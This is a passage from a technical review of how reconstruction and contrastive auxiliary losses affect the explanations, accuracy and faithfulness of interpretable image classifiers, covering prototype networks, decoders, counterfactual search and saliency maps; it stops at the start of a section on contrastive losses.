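# Reconstruction and Contrastive Losses for Interpretable Image Classifiers: Effects on Explanations, Accuracy and Robustness

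## Classifiers, latent spaces and auxiliary losses

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples by adjusting the network's parameters to reduce a single number, the loss. The trained network is often accurate, but it is usually hard to tell why it gave a particular answer. Some researchers therefore add terms to the loss so that the network's internal description of an image takes a form people can inspect. A reconstruction loss makes that description keep enough information for a second network to redraw the image. A contrastive loss pulls together the descriptions of similar images, usually those of the same class, and pushes apart the descriptions of dissimilar ones.

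### From image to label

A classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a classification layer, which turns that vector into a probability for each class. The space of vectors that the encoder produces is called the latent space. The classification layer receives only a point in this space, not the image.

For example, *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 512 numbers, and a single linear layer turns those into ten scores, one per class. The softmax function then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

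The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For one image it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class:

L_class = −log p(correct class)

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the training images. The loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the probability of the right class approaches one.

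### Why the latent space comes out unreadable

Cross-entropy depends on the image only through the probability that the network gives the correct label. If two networks both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 on a picture of a waterbird, they have the same loss on that picture, even if one relies on the bill and the other on the lake.

The latent space has a similar freedom. The score for a class is the inner product of the latent vector z with that class's weight vector w, plus a constant. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every z by Az and every w by the inverse transpose of A times w leaves every score unchanged. One can therefore rotate, stretch or shear the latent space without altering any prediction, and nothing in the loss ties a particular coordinate to wing colour or bill length. The CIFAR-10 network has even more freedom, because its ten weight vectors span at most ten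 of the 512 latent dimensions, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an ideal case in which two classifiers give identical probabilities on every input. If their vectors also span the latent space, a linear map carries one latent space onto the other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes the same ideal as perfect optimisation on infinite data. Real training only approximates this ideal, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that two classifiers can both have cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero without any linear map aligning their latent spaces.

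They found a mild version of this in practice with two CIFAR-10 classifiers of identical design, which reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one classifier, but between the automobiles and the horses in the other. Both networks had latent vectors of only two numbers, far fewer than usual. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar latent spaces. It is not yet known how often full-sized classifiers differ in this way.

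*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) argues the opposite case, that under certain assumptions about how the data arose, a classifier at the global optimum of its loss recovers the factors behind the data up to a simple transformation. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee applies at the optimum, while the counterexamples, like trained networks, fall just short of it.

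Cross-entropy does shape the latent space, but in a way that discards differences between images of the same class. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes what happens late in training: the vectors of each class move towards their average, and the class averages move as far apart as they can. At the extreme, known as class collapse, every image of a class has nearly the same latent vector. The vectors then distinguish gulls from sparrows but no longer show whether a gull was flying or sitting. The textbook's remedy is to add a decoder, a network that turns a latent vector back into an image, and to require that the reconstructed image be close to the original.

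### The composite objective

A decoder's error and a contrastive loss can both enter the training as extra terms:

L = L_class + a L_rec + b L_con

Here L_rec is the reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared difference between the pixels of the image and its reconstruction, and L_con is the contrastive loss. Both are auxiliary losses, meaning that they are added to the classification loss, and the weights a and b set their influence.

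When a and b are both zero, the result is an ordinary classifier. When a is very small, the decoder barely affects the encoder, and the reconstructions show at best what an ordinary classifier happened to keep. As a grows, the labels have less influence and the encoder approaches that of a plain autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and reconstruct images. *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (2018) notes that images that look alike then end up close together in the latent space. These images can still belong to different classes, since pictures of two bird species over the same stretch of water share most of their pixels.

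A large b has a different effect when class labels decide which images count as similar, because the contrastive term then carries class information. Arrighi and colleagues used the limiting case, training encoders on a contrastive loss alone, then freezing them and fitting a linear classification layer with cross-entropy. A large b reduces variety within a class, because the loss pulls images of the same class together. The two auxiliary losses can therefore work against each other, since the reconstruction term preserves differences that the contrastive term shrinks.

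A loss weight means little on its own because the loss terms differ in scale. A squared error summed over every pixel of a photograph can be far larger in magnitude than a single log-probability. *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* (2025) multiplies its classification term by 50 to keep reconstruction from dominating the training, which is equivalent to using a small value of a in the notation above. Weights can therefore be compared across papers only if the papers scale their losses in the same way.

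Doubling the weight of an auxiliary loss does not double its effect. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a loss that uses boxes drawn around the object to steer the network towards the features inside them. On photographs of birds, raising the weight from 0.25 to 2 improved the match between the classifier's heatmaps and the boxes from 0.654 to 0.717, out of a maximum of 1. At a weight of 4, the match was 0.716. Accuracy held up throughout, though each result comes from a single training run.

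Which loss counts as auxiliary depends on whether the model started as a classifier or an autoencoder. The 2018 work and the melanoma model both start with an autoencoder and attach a classifier to it. *An Interpretable Representation Learning Approach for Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (2025) does the same with brain scans, and tries a classification term and two contrastive terms as alternatives. The objective has the same form from either starting point, but reconstruction often gets far more weight in a model that started as an autoencoder.

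### Kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions credited with a prediction. Grad-CAM, the most widely used method of computing one for convolutional networks, uses the activations of a late layer, which form a coarse spatial grid with several hundred channels. It takes the gradient of a class's score with respect to those activations and averages it over the grid to get a weight for each channel. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the resulting heatmap to the size of the image.

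A prototype is a learned latent vector that represents a typical example. A prototype-based classifier compares a new image with its prototypes and labels it by resemblance, so its explanations take the form "this wing is like that typical wing". A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the image that the classifier would label differently, such as the same bird with a longer bill. Producing one requires a way to make realistic changes. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) proposes learning directions in an image generator's latent space that correspond to actual labels, so that moving along a direction changes the corresponding attribute in the image.

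Some of these explanations are produced after training, and others are part of the model. In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) put Grad-CAM in the first group, since it can reveal that a trained classifier relies on the wrong thing but offers no way to correct it. Prototype networks belong to the second group because they label an image by comparing it with prototypes, though this sometimes reduces accuracy. Auxiliary losses don't fit neatly into either group, because they act during training but the explanation may still come afterwards, as when someone runs Grad-CAM on an encoder trained with a contrastive loss. The reason to intervene during training, according to Liang and colleagues, is that ordinary training does nothing to encourage heatmaps to fall in sensible places.

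An explanation built into a model can still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is the attention mechanism of language models, which many researchers took for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

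Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Explanations that are highly plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

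The Waterbirds dataset is the standard example in vision. Most of its training pictures show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that ordinary classifiers get 96.8% of its test pictures right on average, but only 75.8% in the worst combination of bird and background. The classifiers evidently rely on the background. Suppose the heatmap for a gull on a lake neatly covers the gull, but replacing the lake with a forest changes the answer to "landbird". The heatmap is plausible, because an ornithologist would approve of it, but unfaithful, because it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the lake.

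Wang and Lu's experiments suggest how a heatmap can highlight the bird even when the prediction depends on the background. They took a picture and a copy with its background removed or replaced. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the original's activations at the background positions with the copy's. In early layers, this removed most of the background's effect on the prediction. From about 60% of the way through the network, it typically no longer removed most of the effect, and by then information about the background had spread to other positions. Wang and Lu did not test heatmaps, but Grad-CAM uses a late layer, so a bright patch over the bird could well reflect information about the water.

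Liang and colleagues produced the mismatch deliberately by training classifiers on photographs of pets in which the species was correlated with the background. One classifier, trained with a loss on the heatmap itself, placed about 62% of the heatmap's weight inside the box around the animal. Swapping the background still reversed 74% of its predictions, and it did no better than guessing when it had only the animal to rely on.

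Heatmaps sometimes reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that had learned to label any image with a white square in the corner as an automobile. Grad-CAM peaked on that corner in every marked image and in 92% of images without the square. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the training pictures of sheep and got the opposite result. When the classifier mistook an unmarked sheep for a cow, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. This is weaker evidence than the first result because it comes from a single displayed image rather than a measured rate. Still, the two results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and varies with the model and the task. Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly,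 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open problem.

There are three questions to ask about any claim that an auxiliary loss has made a classifier more interpretable. What can people explain with the loss that they could not explain without it? How much does the loss worsen the classifier, especially its accuracy? Are the explanations more faithful, or only more pleasant to look at?

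## Reconstruction losses and what a decoder can show

For an encoder f, a decoder g and n training images, the reconstruction loss is

L_rec = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The squared double bars stand for the sum, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the redrawing and the original. Some researchers divide this sum by the number of pixels, which changes only the scale.

Researchers use reconstruction loss in three ways. They add it to the classification loss when training the encoder. They also use it to inspect a finished classifier by training a decoder on its latent vectors while leaving the classifier unchanged. When searching for counterfactual explanations, they use the reconstruction error of a separate autoencoder to penalize unrealistic images.

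Squared error affects all of these pictures, because it trains decoders to blur any detail that the latent vector does not determine. When a latent vector fits several different images, the redrawing with the lowest expected error is their average. Suppose that a pixel is white (1) in half of those images and black (0) in the other half. Drawing it grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, while drawing it black or white gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average.

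Squared error also weights every pixel equally. In a 224 by 224 photograph of a gull on a lake, the bill might cover 100 of the 50,176 pixels. A decoder that gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5 adds 0.0005 to the mean squared error. Shifting the brightness of the whole picture by 0.05, which few people would notice, adds 0.0025. Training under this loss therefore rewards an encoder far more for recording the lake than the bill.

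### A prototype network for handwritten digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early classifier that explains its answers with a decoder. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. The encoder reduces the 784 pixel values to 40 numbers between 0 and 1. The network also stores 15 prototypes, which are vectors of 40 numbers that start out random and change during training. For an image with latent vector z, it computes the squared distance to each prototype:

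d_j = ‖z − p_j‖², for j = 1, …, 15

The score for digit k is a weighted sum of these distances, and a softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities:

v_k = Σ_j W_kj d_j

Training adjusts the 150 weights in W along with everything else. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype and W is the negative identity matrix, so the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype. With learned weights, the distance to each prototype can affect the score for every class.

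The training loss has four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the cross-entropy and R is the reconstruction loss. The other two terms tie the prototypes to the data:

R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(xᵢ) − p_j‖²

R₁ penalises the distance from each of the m prototypes to the nearest training image in the latent space, which keeps every prototype close to at least one real image. R₂ penalises the distance from each training image to its nearest prototype, which gathers the images around the prototypes and spreads the prototypes over the data. Li and colleagues searched for the nearest image only within the current batch of 250, because searching the whole training set at every step would take too long.

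They set λ, λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.05. After training, the average reconstruction error was 4.22 per image, or 0.0054 per pixel, which means a typical error of about 7% of the range from black to white. With a weight of 0.05, this adds 0.21 to the loss, as much as the cross-entropy on an image when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.81. The reconstruction term therefore still had a real influence late in training.

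Because the prototypes lie in the latent space, the decoder can turn them into images. The 15 images are sharp and mostly look like ordinary handwriting. Three look like a 6, three like a 2, two like a 3, and one like each of the other seven digits. The three 6s differ in slant and where the loop closes.

Li and colleagues traced the prediction for one test image of a 6. The image was closest to the three prototypes that look like a 6, and much closer to one of them than to the other two. The network gave the digit 6 a probability of 99.99%.

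The weights show how the distances lead to this answer. A prototype generally has a large negative weight for the digit it resembles, so an image far from it gets a lower score for that digit. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0. A 6 lies far from this prototype, so its score for 0 drops sharply. The three 6-like prototypes have weights of about −11 for the class 6, but their distances are small, so the score for 6 drops little. The network therefore works largely by elimination, and "this looks like that 6" fairly summarizes the result but leaves out most of the calculation.

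A user who sees only a prototype's picture can misjudge which class it matters most for. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weight for the class 2 is −2.69, weaker than its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14). Li and colleagues point out that it would resemble a 7 without its tail, and an 8 if its ends met.

The network got 99.22% of the MNIST test images right. Replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of the same size gave 99.24%, and removing the decoder as well gave 99.23%. On 10,000 test images, these are differences of two images and one image from the original network. MNIST is so easy that it could hardly show whether the prototype layer and decoder reduce accuracy.

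Li and colleagues also trained the network to classify computer-drawn cars by viewing angle, with 11 possible angles and 11 prototypes. It classified 93.5% of the 154 test images correctly, one image fewer than a version without the decoder and the prototype layer (94.2%).

They used the cars to test R₁ and R₂. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars, whether or not R₂ was present. The decoder had learned to reconstruct images only from the latent vectors of real images, and nothing kept the prototypes near those vectors. Without R₂, the prototypes looked real, but several were alike and together they didn't cover the range of images.

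With both terms in place, all the prototypes had the same "average" colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant in how the network determined a car's angle. That may well be true, but the decoded images don't establish it, because a prototype in the middle of a group of differently coloured cars could decode to an average colour even if the latent space encoded each car's colour precisely.

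### ProtoVAE and its blurred prototypes

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) replaced the plain autoencoder with a variational one. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single point, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample around μ. This trains the decoder on neighbouring points too, so it better handles latent vectors that no training image produced. A variational autoencoder also has a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the encoder's output departs from a chosen Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

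The usual choice is one Gaussian centred on zero for all images, which makes the classes hard to separate. ProtoVAE has a separate Gaussian around each prototype. For one image, the loss is

L_VAE = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_j s_j KL( N(μ, σ) ‖ N(p_j, I) )

Here x̂ is the redrawing, and the sum covers only the prototypes of the image's own class. The weights s_j add up to one and are largest for the prototypes most similar to the image. For Gaussians, the KL divergence equals half the squared distance between μ and p_j plus a term that depends only on the spread. The loss therefore pulls images towards prototypes much as R₂ does, but it pulls each image only towards prototypes of its own class.

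The full training loss adds a cross-entropy term and a term that keeps prototypes of the same class apart from each other. The classifier converts each squared distance d into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and combines the similarities linearly. Each class has five or ten prototypes, depending on the dataset.

Gautam and colleagues tested these terms on MNIST. Removing the KL term lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 58.8% and made the decoded prototypes unreliable. When they also removed the term that separates prototypes, accuracy was 98.9%. A likely reason is that the separating term drives prototypes away from the data when there is no KL term to keep them close to it.

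They compared ProtoVAE with an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, and with ProtoPNet, a prototype network from 2019 whose prototypes are patches of training images. The figures are mean accuracies over four runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.5% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 67.8% |
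| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7% | 87.5% | 58.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3% | 92.2% | 88.6% |

ProtoVAE matched or slightly beat the ordinary classifier, but the encoders were small, with only four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. When Gautam and colleagues switched to ResNet-18, a larger network pretrained on a large photograph collection, ProtoVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.5%. The table therefore shows that the extra terms did not reduce a modest classifier's accuracy on small images, but it does not show how they would affect a strong one.

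The prototypes are clear for digits and clothes but blurred for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Gautam and colleagues take the blur as a sign that each prototype represents the average of a group of images, which is what squared error would produce. Using more prototypes makes the groups smaller and the pictures sharper. The automobile prototypes are hard to recognize as cars with three per class, but with 20 the cars' orientations become visible.

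A higher weight on the reconstruction loss also sharpens the pictures. In the sketches, the cats' whiskers appear once the weight reaches 100. On the house numbers, a ResNet-18 version classified 91.2% correctly with a weight of 10, compared with 92.2% at the standard weight of 1.

Gautam and colleagues then tested ProtoVAE's explanations. For each prototype, they computed a heatmap of how much each pixel in a test image contributes to the image's similarity to that prototype. They masked the half of the pixels with the lowest values and measured how far the similarity fell. A good heatmap should give a small drop, because the masked pixels should contribute little. The average drop on CIFAR-10 was 6.6% for ProtoVAE and 11.6% for ProtoPNet. On MNIST it was 0.4% for ProtoVAE and 3.4% for ProtoPNet.

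In another test, they started from a random image, added the real pixels in order of their heatmap values, and tracked the predicted probabilities. ProtoVAE's ordering did better than ProtoPNet's on all three datasets. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's ordering did worse than a random one.

These results support the heatmaps, which are computed by tracing a similarity score back through the encoder. They aren't evidence about the decoded prototypes, because the decoder isn't used to compute a heatmap. A model could pass both tests and still decode its prototypes into misleading pictures.

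### Successors that show real images

More recent prototype models have largely stopped decoding their prototypes. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), which shares its first two authors with *ProtoVAE*, introduces KMEx, a method with no decoder or reconstruction loss. KMEx takes a trained classifier, clusters each class's latent vectors and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. It then labels a new image by its nearest prototype and illustrates that prototype with the closest training images. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) treats ProtoPNet and its descendants, which also show real image patches, as the state of the art.

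Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, kept the decoder. Their model has one prototype per class and classifies each image by its distance from the prototypes. On CIFAR-10 it classified 65.1% of images correctly, against 69.0% for a comparable model with a separate, opaque classifier. With ProtoVAE's data augmentation, their model reached 76.8% and ProtoVAE 76.6%.

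The decoded prototypes were most useful on photographs of faces. The model's prototype for "smiling" looked like a woman, which suggested a bias in the classifier that Haselhoff and colleagues could check. They measured the accuracy for each sex and found a small gap, with 91.1% for women and 89.9% for men.

*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) trains with a reconstruction loss but shows real images. The network stores 2,000 training images with their labels as prototypes. Given a new image, it repeatedly compares a latent vector with those of the prototypes and updates the vector with a mixture of the best matches. After 24 rounds, it classifies the image from a similar mixture of the stored labels, redraws it with a decoder, and displays the three stored images with the highest activations.

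Kim and Ha left ProtoVAE out of their comparisons on skin lesions and bird species because its prototypes there were too blurred to be informative. On CIFAR-10, they used another network's features to score how different a prototype looks from the image it is meant to explain. ProtoVAE scored 0.75 and their model scored 0.54, where lower is better. Their model's prototypes are stored photographs, which are already sharp, so part of this gap reflects sharpness rather than better matching.

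Another of their tests measures the matching more directly. They trained on CIFAR-100 with only 20 broad labels, such as "tree", and checked whether the top prototype came from the same narrow class as the image, such as "oak". It did 39.9% of the time, against 19.5% for the best earlier model. Each broad class contains five narrow ones, so picking at random within the correct broad class would score 20%. The new model therefore clearly matched images on something finer than the broad class, while the earlier model showed no sign of doing so.

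Kim and Ha's model has the best recent result for a prototype model with a reconstruction loss, but there is little evidence that the loss is responsible. When they removed it on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 96.69% to 96.67%, and the measures of prototype quality barely changed. An earlier 30-epoch stage of training also used reconstruction, so if the ablation left that stage unchanged, the loss may already have had its effect on the encoder. They also did not repeat the test with broad and narrow labels in this ablation, although preserved detail would be most likely to show there.

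### Decoding a classifier that is already trained

Researchers can also use a decoder to inspect a classifier trained without a reconstruction loss. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) proposed ClaDec, a method that freezes the classifier and trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the activations of one chosen layer. Details that the layer has discarded should be blurred, altered or missing in the reconstructions.

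The decoder might also cause a poor redrawing. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a second network with the same architecture purely as an autoencoder, and show its redrawing next to the first network's. Only flaws that are absent from the autoencoder's redrawing count as evidence about the classifier.

Li and colleagues also trained their prototype network on Fashion-MNIST and concluded that it had learned to rely on outlines, because the decoded clothes had lost their stripes and collars. But in Schneider and Vlachos's pictures of handbags from the same dataset, fine texture disappeared from both the classifier's reconstruction and the autoencoder's, even though the autoencoder was trained without labels. Missing texture is therefore weak evidence about what a classifier relies on. Shades of grey are more informative, because the autoencoder reproduced them and the classifier's decoder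 did not.

Schneider and Vlachos also trained the decoder with a mixture of two losses:

L = (1 − α) ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_class(C(x̂), y)

C is the frozen classifier and y the image's true label. At α = 0, the decoder only tries to match the original image. As α increases, training puts more weight on redrawings that the classifier labels correctly. They judged the results partly by training a new classifier on the redrawings and measuring its accuracy. For one of their networks, the results on clothing were:

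| α | Reconstruction loss | Frozen classifier's loss on the redrawings | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 4.4 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.75 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.03 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.0 | 90.3% |

At low values of α, the handbags have handles of many shapes, but at higher values the handles become nearly uniform. At α = 1, people can no longer recognise the pictures, although the frozen classifier labels them almost perfectly.

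The classifier and its activations were the same in every row, and only the decoder's training differed. The appearance of a decoded image is therefore partly the researcher's choice. Schneider and Vlachos regard the images at high α as more faithful to the classifier, because new classifiers learn better from them. That is debatable, because the added term rewards decoded images that the classifier labels correctly, and a decoder can produce such images by adding cues for the correct class, whether or not the classifier relied on those cues in the original image.

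A decoder also fills gaps with whatever was common in its training data. In one CIFAR-100 example, the original photograph shows a Black girl with fluffy hair, but the reconstruction from the classifier's last layer shows a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos read this as a sign that the classifier does not capture less common looks. The reconstruction does suggest that the last layer had lost the girl's appearance, and the classifier mislabeled her. But the layer need not represent a white woman. If its activations indicate little more than "woman", the decoder draws the kind of woman most common in its training data.

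### Reconstruction error in the search for counterfactuals

One can find a counterfactual explanation by adjusting the original image's pixels by gradient descent until the classifier changes its prediction. This tends to produce tiny, scattered changes that flip the label without making the image look any different to a person. When Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Latent-CF* on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s, the search changed 96.9% of the pixels.

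One remedy is to penalise reconstruction error. The contrastive explanations method, which Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a small change δ to an image x₀, for example to find which features must be absent for the image to keep its label. Its objective includes the term

γ ‖(x₀ + δ) − AE(x₀ + δ)‖²

where AE is an autoencoder trained on real images and γ sets the weight. The autoencoder redraws familiar images well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the changed image is unrealistic. The same signal can help to detect deliberate attacks on a classifier. The autoencoder is separate from the classifier here, and the term does not affect how the classifier works.

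Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the whole search in an autoencoder's latent space. They encoded the image and adjusted the latent vector until the classifier gave the decoded image a probability of 0.5 for the other digit. Their method changed 29.7% of the pixels and took 1.4 seconds per image. A pixel search that combines a reconstruction penalty with several other terms changed only 15.5% but took 7.3 seconds.

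They also scored how typical each pixel's value was for the target digit. Latent search scored 0.133 and the plain pixel search 0.105. A pixel search that mainly avoided changing pixels that rarely vary scored 0.131, almost as high as latent search. The score rates each pixel separately, so it doesn't measure whether the pixels together form a 9.

Searching through a decoder does not guarantee a realistic result. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, used latent search on an ordinary MNIST classifier to turn a 5 into a 1. The classifier gave the resulting image a probability of at least 0.99 of being a 1, but the image did not look like any digit. Using 50 classifiers instead of one made little difference.

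They attribute this to the different shapes of pixel space and latent space. Real images of different classes are far apart in pixel space, and training does not determine what the classifier does in the empty regions between them. A variational autoencoder compresses those regions into thin layers of its latent space, next to the realistic images. The classifier's probability can jump from almost 0 to almost 1 inside such a layer, and the search then stops at an unrealistic image.

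Theobald and colleagues got better results by training the classifier directly on the autoencoder's latent vectors. Its probabilities changed more gradually, and a 6 became a convincing 3 with the same stroke thickness, although the 5 still made a poor 1. But this method explains only the new classifier, so it can't help someone who wants to understand an existing one.

Haselhoff and colleagues' model avoids searching altogether. Once they assume that all the classes have the same spread, the boundary between two classes is flat in the latent space, and a formula gives the nearest point with any desired probability:

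z′ = z + κw, where κ = (δ − w·z − b) / (w·w)

The vector w points from one class towards the other, b is a constant, and δ is the desired score, the log-odds between the two classes. The decoder then turns z′ into an image. The formula is exact in the latent space, but the user sees the image, and encoding it again may give a different vector. Haselhoff and colleagues added a loss to reduce this mismatch, and measured the mismatch by comparing the requested probability with the probability the classifier assigned to the decoded image.

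A closely related formula that adjusts for the spread of each latent coordinate gave a correlation of 0.95 for telling 0s from 1s but only 0.82 for telling whether a face was smiling. Moving straight towards the other class's prototype raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.89 but made the images blurrier and less realistic.

Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can also hide a weakness in the classifier. The scatter of tiny pixel changes looks useless, but it does flip the classifier's answer, so it accurately describes what the classifier responds to. Restricting the search to images that an autoencoder can produce does not reveal this sensitivity. The resulting counterfactual shows how the classifier behaves on plausible images, which is often what a user wants to know, but it makes the classifier's reasoning look better than it is.

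### Information present and information used

A decoder shows what the latent vector contains, but the classifier may ignore much of it. Explanations based on a decoder usually rely on the invalid inference that if the decoder can draw a feature from this vector, the classifier uses that feature.

Schneider and Vlachos showed that a classifier's activations can contain a lot of information about an image that the classifier doesn't use in its answers. They applied ClaDec to classifiers at different stages of training, including an untrained one with random weights. The untrained classifier had 10% accuracy on ten kinds of clothing, which is chance level, but its decoder had a reconstruction loss of 5.4, lower than the 6.1 for the fully trained classifier, which had 90.4% accuracy. A new classifier trained on the reconstructions from the untrained one reached 85%.

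Training thus reduced the information available for reconstruction while making the network far better at its task. Schneider and Vlachos illustrate why with an encoder that can keep only one number per image. The best number for reconstruction is the image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, but classification works best with the direction that separates the classes, which may be different.

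A decoder can also show information that a trained classifier doesn't use. In Arrighi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, most of the independent directions in the latent space have no effect on the class scores, but a decoder can use all of them. Moving a latent vector along one of the unused directions could turn the lake behind a gull into a forest in the decoded picture without changing any class score.

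A reconstruction loss can widen the gap between what the decoder shows and what the classifier uses, because it trains the encoder to keep whatever covers many pixels. If the classification layer ignores a lake in the background, the decoder will still show it, and a user may wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on it. A user may also miss the classifier's dependence on a small mark that the decoder never learned to reproduce because the mark adds so little to the squared error.

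Reconstructions are better evidence of what a classifier doesn't use than of what it does use. A classification layer that receives only the latent vector can't use information that the vector lacks. If a strong decoder fails to recover the colour of a car, the classifier probably doesn't use that colour. A weak decoder may miss information that is there. Schneider and Vlachos's reference autoencoder shows what the decoder could recover from a latent vector trained for reconstruction, but the classifier may still store the colour in a form that the decoder failed to learn.

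Defenders of prototype networks can reasonably reply that the final scores in Li and colleagues' network depend only on the distances to the prototypes. In an ordinary classifier, the decoder plays no part in computing the scores. Li and colleagues therefore describe their network's explanations as faithful to what it computes. This is correct for the distances, and no heatmap or decoder added after training offers the same guarantee.

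However, it does not extend to the pictures. A distance combines differences in all 40 latent dimensions into a single number. Suppose a network of this kind sorts birds, and one prototype decodes to a gull on a lake. A new photograph of a gull on a lake lies close to that prototype. The distance is part of the decision, but neither the distance nor the picture shows whether the gull or the lake made it small, so a user who reads the explanation as "it has the wings of a gull" is adding information that the network did not provide.

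In the digit network, the 15 prototypes lie in a flat region of at most 14 dimensions, which leaves at least 26 of the 40 latent dimensions at right angles to it. The distances from z to the prototypes determine where z lies along this region and how far it is from the region, but not in which of the other directions. Many latent vectors therefore have the same 15 distances and get the same prediction, although the decoder may turn them into different images. R₂ limits this effect by keeping encoded images near the prototypes, where vectors with the same distances can differ less.

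Some prototypes hardly affect the classifier's decision. Gautam and colleagues reported in 2023 that most existing prototype models "ghost" prototypes, meaning that they learn some the classifier never uses. Such a prototype still decodes to a picture, and a user looking through the whole set would assume it was part of the model's reasoning. The reply about distances therefore holds only for prototypes that demonstrably affect predictions. In the digit network, one can at least check this by reading the weights.

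Showing real images instead of decoded ones removes the blur, but the images still may not show what the classifier relied on. *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* explains an uncertain prediction by retrieving past cases with similar latent vectors. For one lesion with a risk score of 49.5%, it retrieved two benign moles and one melanoma. The retrieval weights all 256 latent numbers equally, whereas the classifier, a set of decision trees, can base its score on any subset of them, so the retrieved cases may resemble the lesion in ways that did not affect the score. For lesions that were melanomas, an average of 44.7% of the five retrieved cases were also melanomas, compared with 26% of the archive.

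*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) compares prototypes with a network's intermediate features to reach information that may be lost before the classifier, and it presents the result as an explanation of the encoder, not of the classifier. Claims about decoded images would be easier to assess if papers made the same distinction explicit.

Testing whether a classifier uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. For the gull, one would replace the lake with a forest, encode the new image, and measure how its distance to each prototype and its class scores change. Li and colleagues did not run such a test. Gautam and colleagues' masking tests on ProtoVAE come closer because they show which pixels a similarity score depends on, but they don't show which parts of the decoded prototype those pixels correspond to.

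## Contrastive losses and the explanations they change

A contrastive loss acts on the latent vectors without a decoder, changing which images lie close together in latent space. This directly affects nearest-example and prototype explanations, which depend on those distances, and less directly affects heatmaps, through the activations that the network averages to get the latent vector.

### Three uses of one word

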